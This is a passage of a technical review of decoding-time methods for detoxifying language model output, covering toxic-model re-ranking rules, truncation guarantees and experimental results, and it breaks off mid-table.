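Li and colleagues knew that $P/Q$ fails when the two models agree. In their example, "unicorn", both models gave the second half of the word a probability of about 0.99, but it scored lower than bad continuations. They kept the formula and changed the candidate set to include only tokens at least one-tenth as probable as the most probable one. When the base model gives one token nearly all the probability, only that token remains, so the score can't affect the choice. A fixed k of 10 or 40 doesn't prevent the failure, because improbable tokens remain candidates.

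The results of self-detoxification are somewhat puzzling, because the formula that Xu and colleagues print should make the text incoherent whenever both models are sure of the next token. Reading $v$ as a probability hardly helps, since the likely token would then have only about a 4% chance of being chosen. The sample continuations in the paper are mostly grammatical, but Xu and colleagues label them cherry-picked.

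A rule that meets the condition can still fail when the models disagree. If the toxic model's probability for the awkward word in the first example were 0.0001 instead of 0.005, the word's chance of being drawn would rise to 64% with $P^2/Q$ and 99% with $P^3/Q^2$. A power rule can reward a low Q without limit, and a small toxic model's estimates for rare words are probably too unreliable to justify this.

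### The subtraction rule

DetoxiGen works with probabilities directly. Niu and colleagues give each candidate the weight

$$P + c\,(P - Q)$$

where $c$ sets the strength. They set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, then divide by the sum. They chose $c$ = 5 after trying every whole number from 1 to 9. Their reason for using probabilities was practical, since in early experiments this worked better than using logits.

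In the four-candidate example with $c$ = 5, the values are 1.9 for "kind", 1.05 for "great", −1.8 for the insult and 0.095 for the awkward word. The lower limit sets the insult's value to 0, so it can no longer appear, which no power rule achieves. With only this limit, the other three words have chances of 0.624, 0.345 and 0.031. The upper limit cuts both "kind" and "great" to 1, which makes them equally likely at 0.477 each and raises the awkward word to 0.045. Making them equally likely seems to be an accident of the formula, because there is no reason to remove the base model's preference between two harmless words.

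Under the subtraction rule, if $P = Q$ for every candidate, the correction is zero and the base model's probabilities stay the same for any value of $c$. Scoring by $1/Q$ or $P/Q$ does not have this property.

### A Bayesian reading

Niu and colleagues don't derive the subtraction rule, but it follows from a simple model of how toxic text arises. The derivation below is a reconstruction and isn't in their paper.

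Let π be the probability, given the prefix, that the text being written is toxic. Assume that the base model's prediction is a mixture of two others: Q, which applies if the text is toxic, and N, which applies if it is not. Then

$$P = \pi Q + (1-\pi) N$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the text is toxic becomes $\pi Q / P$ once a given token has appeared. If π is 5% in the four-candidate example, this probability rises to 15% after the insult, because the toxic model assigns the insult three times the probability that the base model does. It falls to about 1% after "kind".

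The aim of detoxification is to sample from N. Solving the mixture equation for it gives

$$N = \frac{P - \pi Q}{1-\pi} = P + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,(P - Q)$$

This is the subtraction rule with $c = \pi/(1-\pi)$, the odds that the text is toxic. Even odds give $c = 1$. DetoxiGen's $c = 5$ corresponds to $\pi = 5/6$, as if five out of six continuations were toxic.

The derivation depends on three assumptions, and each one is doubtful.

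- Q must be what the base model itself would predict if it knew that the text was toxic. A toxic model that has also learned the style of online comments falls short of this, and DetoxiGen's shared weights may not be enough to prevent it.
- The mixture must hold for every token. N can't be negative, so P must be at least πQ everywhere. In the example, the base model gives the insult a third as much probability as the toxic model does, so π can be at most 1/3 and $c$ at most 0.5.
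- The value of π must be right for the prefix. It should be high after an angry exchange and close to zero after "The capital of France is", whereas a fixed $c$ treats both prefixes alike.

A $c$ of 5 breaks the second assumption because it implies that the probability of toxicity after the insult is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5, and a probability can't exceed 1. Negative weights and weights above 1 are signs of the same failure, since N would be a probability distribution if the mixture held.

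The largest permissible value, $c$ = 0.5, reduces the insult's weight to zero and leaves the other candidates with chances of 0.577, 0.394 and 0.029. Since the insult is already gone, raising $c$ further only changes the balance among the other candidates and starts to remove tokens that the toxic model prefers less strongly. This may be why Niu and colleagues saw little further drop in toxicity above $c$ = 5.

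An accurate estimate of π would often give a much weaker correction. At π = 5%, $c$ is about 0.05, and the insult's chance falls only from 0.217 to 0.194. This is correct under the mixture model, because 85% of the texts in which the word appeared at that point would be non-toxic. Sampling only the base model's non-toxic text would therefore still produce the word sometimes, and removing it takes a stronger correction. For that reason, it is better to choose $c$ by trial, as a correction strength, than to treat it as an estimate of how much text is toxic.

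A similar correction has been derived for diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. "Negative guidance" pushes each step away from an unwanted concept such as nudity. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) uses Bayes' rule to derive a push whose strength depends on the probability that the unwanted concept is appearing. The push is close to zero when that probability is low and grows very large as the probability approaches 1. Most earlier methods used a constant strength, which is a crude approximation of this.

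The parallel between the image formula and the subtraction rule isn't exact, because the image formula changes the gradient of a log-probability while the subtraction rule changes the probability itself. But the odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$ set the strength of the change in both. A text version would recalculate $\pi$ after every token as $\pi Q/P$ and adjust $c$ to match.

Odds are hard to use when π is high because small changes in π then change them greatly. Moving π from 0.50 to 0.51 raises $c$ from 1 to 1.04, but moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 raises $c$ from 49 to 99. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) calls this sensitivity a weakness of the dynamic method because it magnifies any error in the estimate, and notes that working implementations limit the probability. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tries to improve the estimate by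 learning to recognize a class from labeled examples of it and unlabeled examples.

### How the two rules are related

Dekoninck and colleagues object that a strength exponent has no clear Bayesian meaning when the aim is to steer away from something, but the mixture model gives it an approximate one. When $a - b = 1$, the power rule multiplies $P$ by $(P/Q)^b$. The subtraction rule multiplies $P$ by $1 + c - c\,(Q/P)$. If $b = c$, both factors, as functions of $Q/P$, equal 1 at $Q = P$ and have the same slope there, so the subtraction rule's factor is the tangent line to the power rule's factor at that point. Near that point, an exponent of $b$ therefore acts like odds of $b$ to 1 that the text is toxic.

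Further away, the two rules diverge. The table compares the factors at a strength of 2, with no upper limit on the subtraction rule's weights.

| $Q/P$ | Factor under $P^3/Q^2$ | Factor under subtraction, $c$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 40,000 | 2.99 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0 |

The subtraction rule is much safer than $P^3/Q^2$ at the top of the table, because a token's weight can't exceed $1 + c$ times its base probability, however low Q falls. The awkward word with a Q of 0.0001 had a 99% chance of being chosen with $P^3/Q^2$, but has only about a 4% chance with subtraction at $c$ = 5, again without the upper limit.

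The subtraction rule is harsher than power rules on the lowest-scoring tokens. It removes every token for which $Q/P$ is at least $(1+c)/c$, which is 1.2 when $c$ = 5. At that setting, a word can't appear if the toxic model gives it a probability just 20% higher than the base model does, even if it is the obvious next word in a harmless sentence. Power rules make such a word less likely but don't remove it.

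The scale of Q also affects subtraction, but not the power rules. If the toxic model puts most of its probability on slurs outside the candidate set, Q is small for every candidate. Dividing all four Q values in the example by 10 doesn't change the power rules' results, but with subtraction at $c$ = 5, it raises the insult's value from −1.8 to 0.9, so the word survives. Rescaling Q over the candidates first would prevent this, but the formula Niu and colleagues print doesn't include that step.

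### Changing only the tokens that the toxic model prefers

Both kinds of rule penalize tokens with a high Q and reward tokens with a low Q. A one-sided rule only penalizes. It leaves a token's weight at P unless Q is greater than P, so an awkward word gains nothing over other harmless words, however low its Q.

Park and Rudzicz use such a rule, which they took from Schick and colleagues. If Q is greater than P, the weight is

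$$P\, e^{-\lambda (Q-P)}$$

with λ = 100. In the four-candidate example, the insult's weight shrinks by a factor of $e^{-40}$, which in practice removes it. The other three keep their proportions, at 0.556, 0.417 and 0.028.

This penalty depends on the difference between Q and P, not their ratio, so it penalizes common words most. If P is 0.50 and Q is 0.55, the word loses 99.3% of its weight, though the two probabilities are nearly equal. If P is 0.001 and Q is 0.01, the word loses only 59%, though the toxic model assigns it ten times the probability. Slurs are often rare words like the second. At a strength of 2, a power rule would cut the first word's weight by 17% and the second's by 99%, which seems closer to what a user would want.

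Dekoninck and colleagues combine a one-sided rule with a penalty based on the ratio. Where Q is greater than P, the weight is

$$P\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{\lambda/(1-\lambda)}$$

and elsewhere it stays at P. Their usual λ of 0.96 gives an exponent of 24, so a token with a Q only 10% higher than its P loses about 90% of its weight. With a two-sided rule, an exponent of 24 would also multiply the weight of any token with a low Q by an enormous number.

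The rule was tested on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan, with Q obtained by prompting the same model to be toxic. It was compared with a two-sided rule, $P^{2.5}/Q^{1.5}$, and with Schick and colleagues' rule with λ = 10. The table gives the average toxicity score, with perplexity in parentheses.

| Rule | Llama 2 13B | Pythia 12B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toxic model | 0.288 (13.5) | 0.264 (22.9) | 0.269 (19.8) |
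| Difference penalty, one-sided | 0.251 (15.5) | 0.230 (27.7) | 0.253 (22.5) |
| Ratio penalty, two-sided | 0.208 (12.7) | 0.183 (32.4) | 0.190 (23.1) |
| Ratio penalty, one-sided | 0.201 (11.1) | 0.170 (22.9) | 0.193 (19.7) |

The one-sided ratio penalty has the lowest perplexity for all three models, and its toxicity scores are similar to or lower than the two-sided rule's. Its perplexity advantage may be partly due to the way Dekoninck and colleagues measured perplexity. They used the unsteered model, which favors any rule that leaves most of that model's probabilities unchanged. The difference penalty's weak results suggest that being one-sided isn't enough for a penalty to work well, though a λ of 10 also makes the penalty much weaker than the 100 that Park and Rudzicz used.

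Soft Contrastive Decoding is also one-sided, but it adjusts its strength at each step. Shao and colleagues measure how far apart the two models' predictions are and convert the result into a number α between 0 and 1. The method penalizes the tokens with the highest $Q/P$. The number of tokens penalized is a share of the vocabulary set by α, with a minimum of 10 tokens and a maximum of half the vocabulary. Each token's penalty is α times the absolute value of its toxic logit.

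The last step has a flaw, because a model's predictions depend only on the gaps between its logits, while the penalties also change when every logit shifts by the same amount. If two penalized tokens have toxic logits of 8 and 4 and α is 0.5, the penalties are 4 and 2, so the token with the higher toxic probability loses more, as it should. Subtracting 10 from every toxic logit leaves the toxic model's predictions the same, but the two logits become −2 and −6, the penalties become 1 and 3, and the token with the higher toxic probability loses less. Whether the formula works as intended therefore depends on where a particular model's logits lie. Using $\log Q - \log P$, which the method has already calculated to choose the tokens, would avoid the problem.

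Shao and colleagues' comparison of Soft Contrastive Decoding with an ordinary power rule, $P^{1.5}/Q^{0.5}$, had mixed results. They repeated their rewriting experiment with each rule on three more models, again measuring toxicity probability on the categories that the toxic model had learned. On Llama 2 7B, the power rule scored 0.15 and Soft Contrastive Decoding scored 0.16 to 0.20, depending on which of five measures it used for how far apart the predictions are. The power rule scored 0.19 on OPT 6.7B, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for Soft Contrastive Decoding, and 0.20 on Falcon 7B, compared with 0.13 to 0.19. Soft Contrastive Decoding therefore did worse on Llama, as well or better on OPT and better on Falcon, although Shao and colleagues describe the power rule as inferior on all three.

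## What truncation guarantees and what it does not

Most of these scoring rules act only on the candidate set, so their effect depends on whether that set contains the toxic tokens and on which other tokens it contains to replace them.

### Where the toxic tokens are

In their decoding experiments, Xu and colleagues found toxic tokens in the tail of the next-token distribution after creative-writing prompts and among the most probable tokens after toxic prompts. Their top-p results show how far into the tail the toxic tokens lie.

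On the writing prompts, toxicity stayed level until p reached about 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL, so the toxic tokens were mostly in the last 10% of GPT-2 Large's probability mass and the last 20% of CTRL's. Lowering the temperature also lowered toxicity.

With top-k, toxicity on these prompts rises only at larger values of k. GPT-2 Large's average toxicity score was 0.216 at k = 10, 0.206 at k = 20 and 0.209 at k = 40. Xu and colleagues recommend a k between 20 and 40 for creative writing, or a p of 0.8 or 0.9.

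On the toxic prompts, the scores at the same three values of k fell from 0.492 to 0.480 and then 0.470, as a larger k let in more harmless alternatives. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text by extending several partial texts at once, made the output on these prompts considerably more toxic, and tracking more partial texts raised the toxicity further.

GPT-2's output is more toxic than its training data, WebText, which has an average toxicity score of only 0.133. To explain this, Xu and colleagues compared how often each token occurs in WebText with the average probability GPT-2 gives it. The two are closely correlated (0.96), but GPT-2's distribution is flatter, so random sampling produces rare tokens, including toxic ones, more often than they occur in WebText.

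This can't be the whole explanation, because the score is still 0.216 at k = 10, where the sampler never reaches the tail. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which ask for stories ("You are a god that hunts other gods"), since fiction may score higher than ordinary web pages. A word's overall frequency is also a poor guide to its rank at a particular point in a text. A swearword can be rare in WebText and still be the most probable token after an angry sentence.

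Later models also rank toxic tokens at the top after toxic prompts. *DecodingTrust* (2023) compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, with sampling from the full distribution on the 1,200 most toxic prompts. Under one prompt template, GPT-4's output had a toxicity of 0.17 with greedy decoding and 0.16 with sampling. Under another template, the toxicity was 0.76 with either method.

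In models trained to refuse harmful requests, the refusal usually ranks highest and the unwanted text ranks below it, so raising the temperature weakens refusals, as *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes. Truncation doesn't necessarily prevent this. *SafeChain* (2025) tested reasoning models on harmful requests, and the safety score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing k or p made no significant difference, which suggests that the unsafe answers begin with tokens that ordinary truncation keeps.

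### What follows from truncating first

Xu and colleagues say that truncating first guarantees the quality of the text. Niu and colleagues similarly say that DetoxiGen's tokens are "guaranteed to be plausible as evaluated by the generator" however much the scoring rule changes the probabilities. Liu and colleagues claim only that tokens from the tail cannot return.

Re-ranking gives zero probability to every token outside the candidate set, so ordinary top-k sampling could also have produced any text that re-ranking produces. Truncation does not guarantee that the two methods produce a given text equally often. With k = 40, ordinary top-k sampling could pick the fortieth most likely token at every step, but it almost never does, and the quality of its output depends on how rarely this happens.

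*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) lists some of GPT-2's probabilities. After a prompt that names the capitals of the USA, India and the UK and ends with "The capital of Ghana is", the first token of "Accra" has a probability of 0.99. The second most likely token has 0.0068, the sixth 0.00014 and the twenty-third 0.000012. All of these are candidates at k = 40. Ordinary sampling would draw the twenty-third about once in 83,000 tries. If a scoring rule made all 40 candidates equally likely, sampling would draw it once in 40 tries, about 2,000 times as often, and the claimed guarantee would still hold.

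Small changes per token add up over a text. Suppose the poor candidates at each step have a combined probability of 1%. A 20-token continuation then has an 18% chance of containing at least one poor token. If re-ranking raises the combined probability to 10% per step, the chance becomes 88%.

One poor token can also spoil the tokens after it, because the base model predicts them from a prefix that now contains the mistake. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) shows an extreme case with a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once it picks a word that never followed those four in its training data, it has no useful statistics for the next word either, and the text turns into a string of unrelated words. Neural models recover better, but being among the 40 most probable tokens is a weaker assurance of quality when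 the prefix makes little sense.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $D$ here, separates the effect of truncation from the effect of re-ranking. Let $A$ be the candidates' total probability under the base model, $P'$ the base model's distribution after ordinary truncation and rescaling, and $R$ the distribution after re-ranking. Then

$$D(R \,\|\, P) = \ln\frac{1}{A} + D(R \,\|\, P')$$

The first term comes from truncating and is at most 0.105 when top-p is 0.9. The second term comes from re-ranking. It is zero for ordinary sampling, but truncating to the top k does not limit how large it can get.

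*Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proves that, of all distributions that use at most k tokens, the one closest to P is the one top-k sampling uses, which keeps the k most probable tokens in their original proportions. The paper's wider theory allows other ways of dividing the probability among tokens, but all of them depend only on the base model's probabilities. Re-ranking gives two equally probable tokens different weights if the toxic model rates them differently, so this justification for top-k doesn't extend to re-ranking.

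A guarantee of quality would have to limit how much any candidate's probability can rise. Power rules have no such limit, which is how the awkward word in the earlier example could dominate. The subtraction rule has one at DetoxiGen's settings, although Niu and colleagues don't derive it. With $c$ = 5, no candidate's weight can exceed 6 times its base probability P. The candidates hold at least 0.9 of the base model's probability and at most all of the toxic model's, so their weights add up to at least 6 × 0.9 − 5 = 0.4. After normalization, a candidate's probability is therefore at most 6P / 0.4 = 15P. A token with a base probability of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.015, whatever the toxic model predicts.

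One-sided rules also limit how much a candidate's probability can grow. They never raise a weight, so a candidate's probability grows only because other weights shrink. If the tokens that the rule leaves unchanged hold half of the base model's probability, no candidate's probability can more than double.

### When a cut-off admits only real possibilities

The tail exists partly because training heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then appears, so the model gives a little to every word. Hewitt and colleagues treat a model's prediction as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly even spread over the whole vocabulary. In their account, truncation is an attempt to identify which words are possible under the true distribution and discard the rest.

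Newer models still spread some probability over many junk tokens. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes gibberish in otherwise coherent reasoning, including a stray Tibetan token. At such points, the most probable token was a sensible continuation, often "the", and the top three tokens typically held about 70% of the probability. Each junk token was extremely improbable, but there were so many that the sampler sometimes drew one.

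Finlayson and colleagues prove that a high enough cut-off excludes every token that is truly impossible. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability of token $x$, meaning its probability in the kind of text the model learned from. Assume that the model never underestimates a log-probability by more than $\delta$. For every token,

$$\ln p^*(x) - \ln P(x) \le \delta, \quad\text{so}\quad P(x) \ge e^{-\delta}\, p^*(x)$$

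The model's probabilities add up to 1, so it can overestimate one token only by underestimating others. The most it can add to token $x$ is the most it can take from all the rest:

$$P(x) - p^*(x) = \sum_{y \ne x} \big(p^*(y) - P(y)\big) \le (1 - e^{-\delta}) \sum_{y \ne x} p^*(y) \le 1 - e^{-\delta}$$

If a token is impossible, its true probability $p^*(x)$ is zero and the model's probability $P(x)$ is at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$. Any token with a model probability above this cut-off therefore has a nonzero true probability. With $\delta = 0.1$, the cut-off is about 0.095, and the model gives each token at least 90.5% of its true probability.

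Top-k truncation doesn't set such a cut-off, because it fixes the number of tokens, not their probability. At most ten tokens can have a probability of 0.095 or more, since eleven would add up to more than 1, so any k above 10 always admits tokens below the cut-off. In the Ghana example, even k = 2 admits one, because the second token's probability is 0.0068. The k-th token's probability has no positive lower bound, because the first token's can be arbitrarily close to 1.

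A cut-off of 0.095 would be too high for ordinary writing, though. After "My name is", GPT-2's most probable token is "David", with a probability of 0.011, so no token would qualify. In Finlayson and colleagues' tests, the fixed cut-offs that worked best for the four sizes of GPT-2 were 0.0003 and 0.0009. The theorem would justify these only if $\delta$ were equally small, meaning that the model never underestimated any token's probability by more than about 0.1%, which is hardly realistic.

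There is also no useful proven limit on $\delta$. Finlayson and colleagues derive an upper limit equal to the negative logarithm of the smallest probability in the model's prediction. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the smallest probability is at most 1/50,257, which makes the limit at least 10.8 and the matching cut-off at least 0.99998. The theorem is more useful for explaining why cut-offs help than for choosing one.

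The guarantee needs a high cut-off because it allows for the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability falls on one impossible token. Hewitt and colleagues instead assume that the misplaced probability is spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. If 20% of the probability were misplaced and spread evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary, each impossible token would get only about 0.000004, so a very low cut-off would be enough to exclude them all. Real errors probably lie between these cases, since models tend to overrate words that resemble the right one. After "Taylor", for example, GPT-2 gives some probability to "Sw", which Finlayson and colleagues attribute to its similarity to "Swift".

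The theorem also has no bearing on toxicity. The true distribution is that of web text, which contains slurs and threats. A cut-off that kept only tokens possible under that distribution would still keep an insult wherever people on the web write one.

### How the truncation methods compare

The table compares four methods at common settings, using GPT-2's probabilities for the Ghana prompt and for "My name". After "My name", the most probable tokens are "is" (0.96) and "'s" (0.032).

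| Method | Lowest probability a candidate can have | Candidates after the Ghana prompt | Candidates after "My name" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | No lower limit | 40 | 40 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | About 0.000002 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative cut-off, 0.1 | One-tenth of the top token's | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute cut-off, 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 2 | 4 |

Top-p limits the total probability that it discards to 1 − p. It also sets a minimum probability for each token it keeps, but a very low one. With p = 0.9, the tokens not yet chosen hold more than 0.1 in total just before the last token is admitted. That token is the most probable of them, so with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its probability is at least 0.1 divided by 50,257.

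Top-p can also discard good words. A word with a probability just under 1 − p can be removed if the more probable words already add up to p. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. To test how this affects a model stuck in a pattern, Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens five more times. GPT-2 Large kept repeating them in 47% of its continuations with top-p, but in only 23% with an absolute cut-off, which keeps more alternatives. Top-p may also make a model more likely to continue a run of insults, although they didn't test that.

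An absolute cut-off has the opposite problem when many words would fit, because it excludes too many of them. After "The", top-p lets GPT-2 choose from more than ten thousand words, but a cut-off of 0.0009 can keep at most 1,111 tokens. Hewitt and colleagues therefore proposed a cut-off that falls as the distribution becomes more spread out. In about 300 comparisons of long documents, people preferred the text produced with this cut-off 53% of the time and the text produced with top-p 40% of the time.

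The relative cut-off that Li and colleagues use in contrastive decoding, which samplers now often call "min-p", also adapts to the distribution. At their setting of one-tenth, every candidate is at least one-tenth as probable as the base model's top token at that step, so its log-probability is within $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ of the top token's. This holds whatever scoring rule then chooses among the candidates. Top-k gives no such guarantee, and top-p gives only a very weak one. After "My name is", the relative cut-off falls to 0.0011, which leaves at least 21 names.

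Li and colleagues also needed the cut-off because $P/Q$ can be highest for nonsense tokens. In one example, the large model gave the token "Net-Message" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the small model gave it $8 \times 10^{-14}$, so its ratio was nearly 40,000, higher than that of any sensible word. Without the cut-off, perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. The text's score on MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. *PromptCD* (2026) uses the same cut-off for the same reason. Ratio-based scoring therefore needs truncation, even though truncation guarantees less than Xu and colleagues say.

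A stricter cut-off can also produce gains that are wrongly credited to the scoring rule. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), a study of models that describe images, found that sampling with a relative cut-off becomes more like greedy decoding as the cut-off rises. It therefore tests the cut-off without a second model to see how much of the reported gain remains. Detoxification needs the same control because truncation alone changes toxicity. Xu and colleagues include it by reporting results for ordinary top-k sampling at each k they use for re-ranking.

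The Soft Contrastive Decoding formula doesn't truncate the base model's distribution; its k is the number of tokens to penalize. Shao and colleagues object that the masking in earlier contrastive methods removes useful tokens. Leaving the tail in place avoids this, but tail tokens can still be chosen unless the user adds a separate truncation step. This is less dangerous than it would be with a two-sided power rule because the method is one-sided.

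A stricter cut-off can leave detoxification with no alternative to a toxic token. If the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.95, top-p at 0.9 and the relative cut-off both leave the insult as the only candidate, so no scoring rule can avoid it. With k = 40 there are 39 alternatives, though most may be poor. The problem is likely to be worse with modern assistant models. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* that these models often have sharply peaked distributions, so only a few tokens remain after truncation at each step.

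### What is guaranteed about toxicity

Under a power rule, an insult in the candidate set always has some chance of appearing. That chance may be tiny, but at a rate of one harmful reply in 10,000, a service that sends a million replies a day sends about 100 harmful ones. Rates this low are hard to measure by ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates them from about 500 samples by drawing replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for how much more often that version produces harmful text.

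How much re-ranking lowers the chance of an insult depends on how much the base and toxic models' probabilities differ, and after a toxic prompt they may differ very little. Suppose there are only two candidates, an insult with a base probability of 0.90 and a harmless word with 0.10. The table shows the chance of drawing the insult after re-ranking for three values of its probability under the toxic model.

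| Q for the insult | $1/Q$ | $P^3/Q^2$ | Subtraction, $c$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the toxic model agrees with the base model, so $P^3/Q^2$ and the subtraction rule change nothing. The property that keeps these rules from disrupting ordinary text also keeps them from making the insult less likely. Weighting by $1/Q$ cuts the insult's probability to 0.10 because it ignores the base model's preference. On toxic prompts, that preference is a large part of the problem, which may be why Xu and colleagues got the most control with α = 0, despite what that setting does to harmless text.

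If all k candidates are toxic, the next token will be toxic whichever one is picked. At best, re-ranking can favor a milder insult over a harsher one. Because the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, lowering all of them by the same factor has no effect. For example, if the toxic model gives every candidate twice the probability that the base model does, $P^3/Q^2$ divides every weight by four, and the final probabilities are the same as without re-ranking. A larger k makes an all-toxic set less common but lets in less probable tokens, which can lower the quality of the text. Even if all k candidates are harmless, the text can still become toxic a few words later.

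Of these methods, the subtraction rule comes closest to guaranteeing anything about toxicity because it can remove a token, but it does not remove insults that the toxic model has never learned.

The rule can also remove every candidate. Take $c$ = 5 and two candidates with base probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and toxic probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The values are −0.7 and −0.8, both become 0, and the formula divides zero by zero. For this to happen, $(1+c)P$ must be no greater than $cQ$ for every candidate. Adding these up, and using the fact that the Q values can't total more than 1, gives

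$$A \le \frac{c}{1+c}$$

where $A$ is again the candidates' total probability under the base model. With $c$ = 5 the limit is 0.83. DetoxiGen's candidates always hold at least 0.9, so at least one survives, and Niu and colleagues describe no fallback. With top-k the failure is possible. After "My name is", no token has a probability above 0.011, so 40 candidates hold at most 0.44.

Combining the subtraction rule with top-k therefore requires a fallback for when the rule removes every candidate. The usual fallback is the base model's most probable token, which Li, Zenn and colleagues use in ordinary sampling, but after a toxic prompt that token may be the worst insult in the set. Rescaling both P and Q over the candidates before subtracting always leaves at least one token, because the values of $P + c(P - Q)$ then add up to 1 and at least one must be positive, but the remaining token may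 still be toxic. Another option is to raise k until a token remains. This eventually works, since both models' probabilities add up to 1 over the whole vocabulary, but the token may barely fit the sentence. A service that can accept neither a toxic token nor a nonsensical one has to end the text there or go back and rewrite an earlier part.

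## What the experiments found

The early experiments with toxic models used GPT-2, a family of text predictors from 2019 with no assistant training. Later ones used Llama 2, OPT and Falcon, which are larger but also old by now. The GPT-2 results are weak evidence of how toxic a current product would be, but they are useful because they compare several versions of the method in detail.

### Self-detoxification on GPT-2

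Xu and colleagues tested re-ranking on the writing prompts and toxic prompts from their decoding experiments. They also ran the method in reverse, weighting each candidate by Q instead of 1/Q to favor tokens with high probability under the toxic model. The table gives the average toxicity score, with variety (the mean of Distinct-1 and Distinct-2) in parentheses.

| Prompts | k | Ordinary sampling | Re-ranking | Reversed re-ranking |
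|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10 | 0.216 (0.541) | 0.140 (0.827) | 0.240 (0.368) |
| Writing | 20 | 0.206 (0.624) | 0.134 (0.814) | 0.257 (0.499) |
| Writing | 40 | 0.209 (0.680) | 0.140 (0.772) | 0.277 (0.593) |
| Toxic | 10 | 0.492 (0.617) | 0.261 (0.806) | 0.580 (0.327) |
| Toxic | 20 | 0.480 (0.687) | 0.237 (0.740) | 0.588 (0.443) |
| Toxic | 40 | 0.470 (0.732) | 0.242 (0.709) | 0.596 (0.539) |

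Re-ranking lowered toxicity by about a third on the writing prompts and about half on the toxic ones, and the choice of k made little difference. GPT-2's output on the writing prompts became roughly as toxic as its training text (0.133). The re-ranked output on the toxic prompts was still more toxic than GPT-2's output on the writing prompts without re-ranking.

The reversed run tests whether the toxic model's scores are related to toxicity. They probably are, since toxicity rose in all six cases. But the test is confounded, because the toxic model is still mostly an ordinary language model and gives high probability to words that fit the sentence. Weighting by Q therefore favors common words, and weighting by 1/Q favors unusual ones, whether or not they are toxic.

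After a toxic prompt, the most likely words are often toxic, so avoiding likely words would lower toxicity even if the second model hadn't been trained on toxic text. After a writing prompt, toxic words are mostly unlikely, so avoiding likely words should raise toxicity if it has any effect. The fall in toxicity from 0.216 to 0.140 on the writing prompts is therefore better evidence that the toxic training helped than the larger fall on the toxic prompts. Re-ranking with an ordinary GPT-2 Small would have shown how much of each fall came from the toxic training, but Xu and colleagues didn't include that test.

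At k = 10, re-ranking raised variety on the writing prompts from 0.541 to 0.827. This isn't evidence of better text, since a string of random words would score close to 1. Drawing more evenly from the candidates also raises variety, as does increasing k. Ordinary sampling rises from 0.541 at k = 10 to 0.680 at k = 40 because it draws more improbable words.

With re-ranking, the output becomes less varied as k grows, and on the toxic prompts at k = 40 it is slightly less varied than with ordinary sampling. A likely reason is that 1/Q puts most of the weight on the candidate with the lowest Q. A larger candidate set contains more extreme values of Q, so the weights become less even and the same odd words may be chosen repeatedly.

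Xu and colleagues didn't test their claim that the method avoids damaging fluency. They report no perplexity for the re-ranked text, and they ran no human evaluation because they didn't want to expose annotators to highly toxic text. One of their hand-picked samples, "This week has reminded white folks everywhere", is an incomplete sentence.

The main comparison is with PPLM, an earlier method that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal states at every step. At k = 10, PPLM only lowered toxicity to 0.187 on the writing prompts and 0.460 on the toxic ones, and its text was very repetitive, with variety scores of 0.132 and 0.188. PPLM is a weak baseline, though, and had almost no effect on toxicity when Liu and colleagues tested it on non-toxic prompts.

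PPLM did much better on "adversarial triggers", nonsense strings that earlier researchers had found to provoke toxic text from GPT-2. With these triggers, 318 of 500 samples from ordinary GPT-2 were toxic, and both PPLM and self-detoxification reduced this to 23. On plain prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, the count fell from 15 of 150 samples to 10 with PPLM and 6 with self-detoxification. Xu and colleagues copied the figures for GPT-2 and PPLM from the PPLM paper, which used GPT-2 Medium. If they ran their own method on GPT-2 Large, the self-detoxification figures come from a different model than the GPT-2 figures they are compared with.

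The evidence for weighting by 1/Q comes from a single paper, and nobody seems to have published a replication of its experiments. Later researchers who wanted a toxic-model baseline have generally used DExperts, often without its expert model.

### The toxic model with and without an expert

Liu and colleagues measured fluency by calculating perplexity with GPT-2 XL. The table shows their results for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, along with DetoxiGen's reported result for the same base model and kind of test.

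| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
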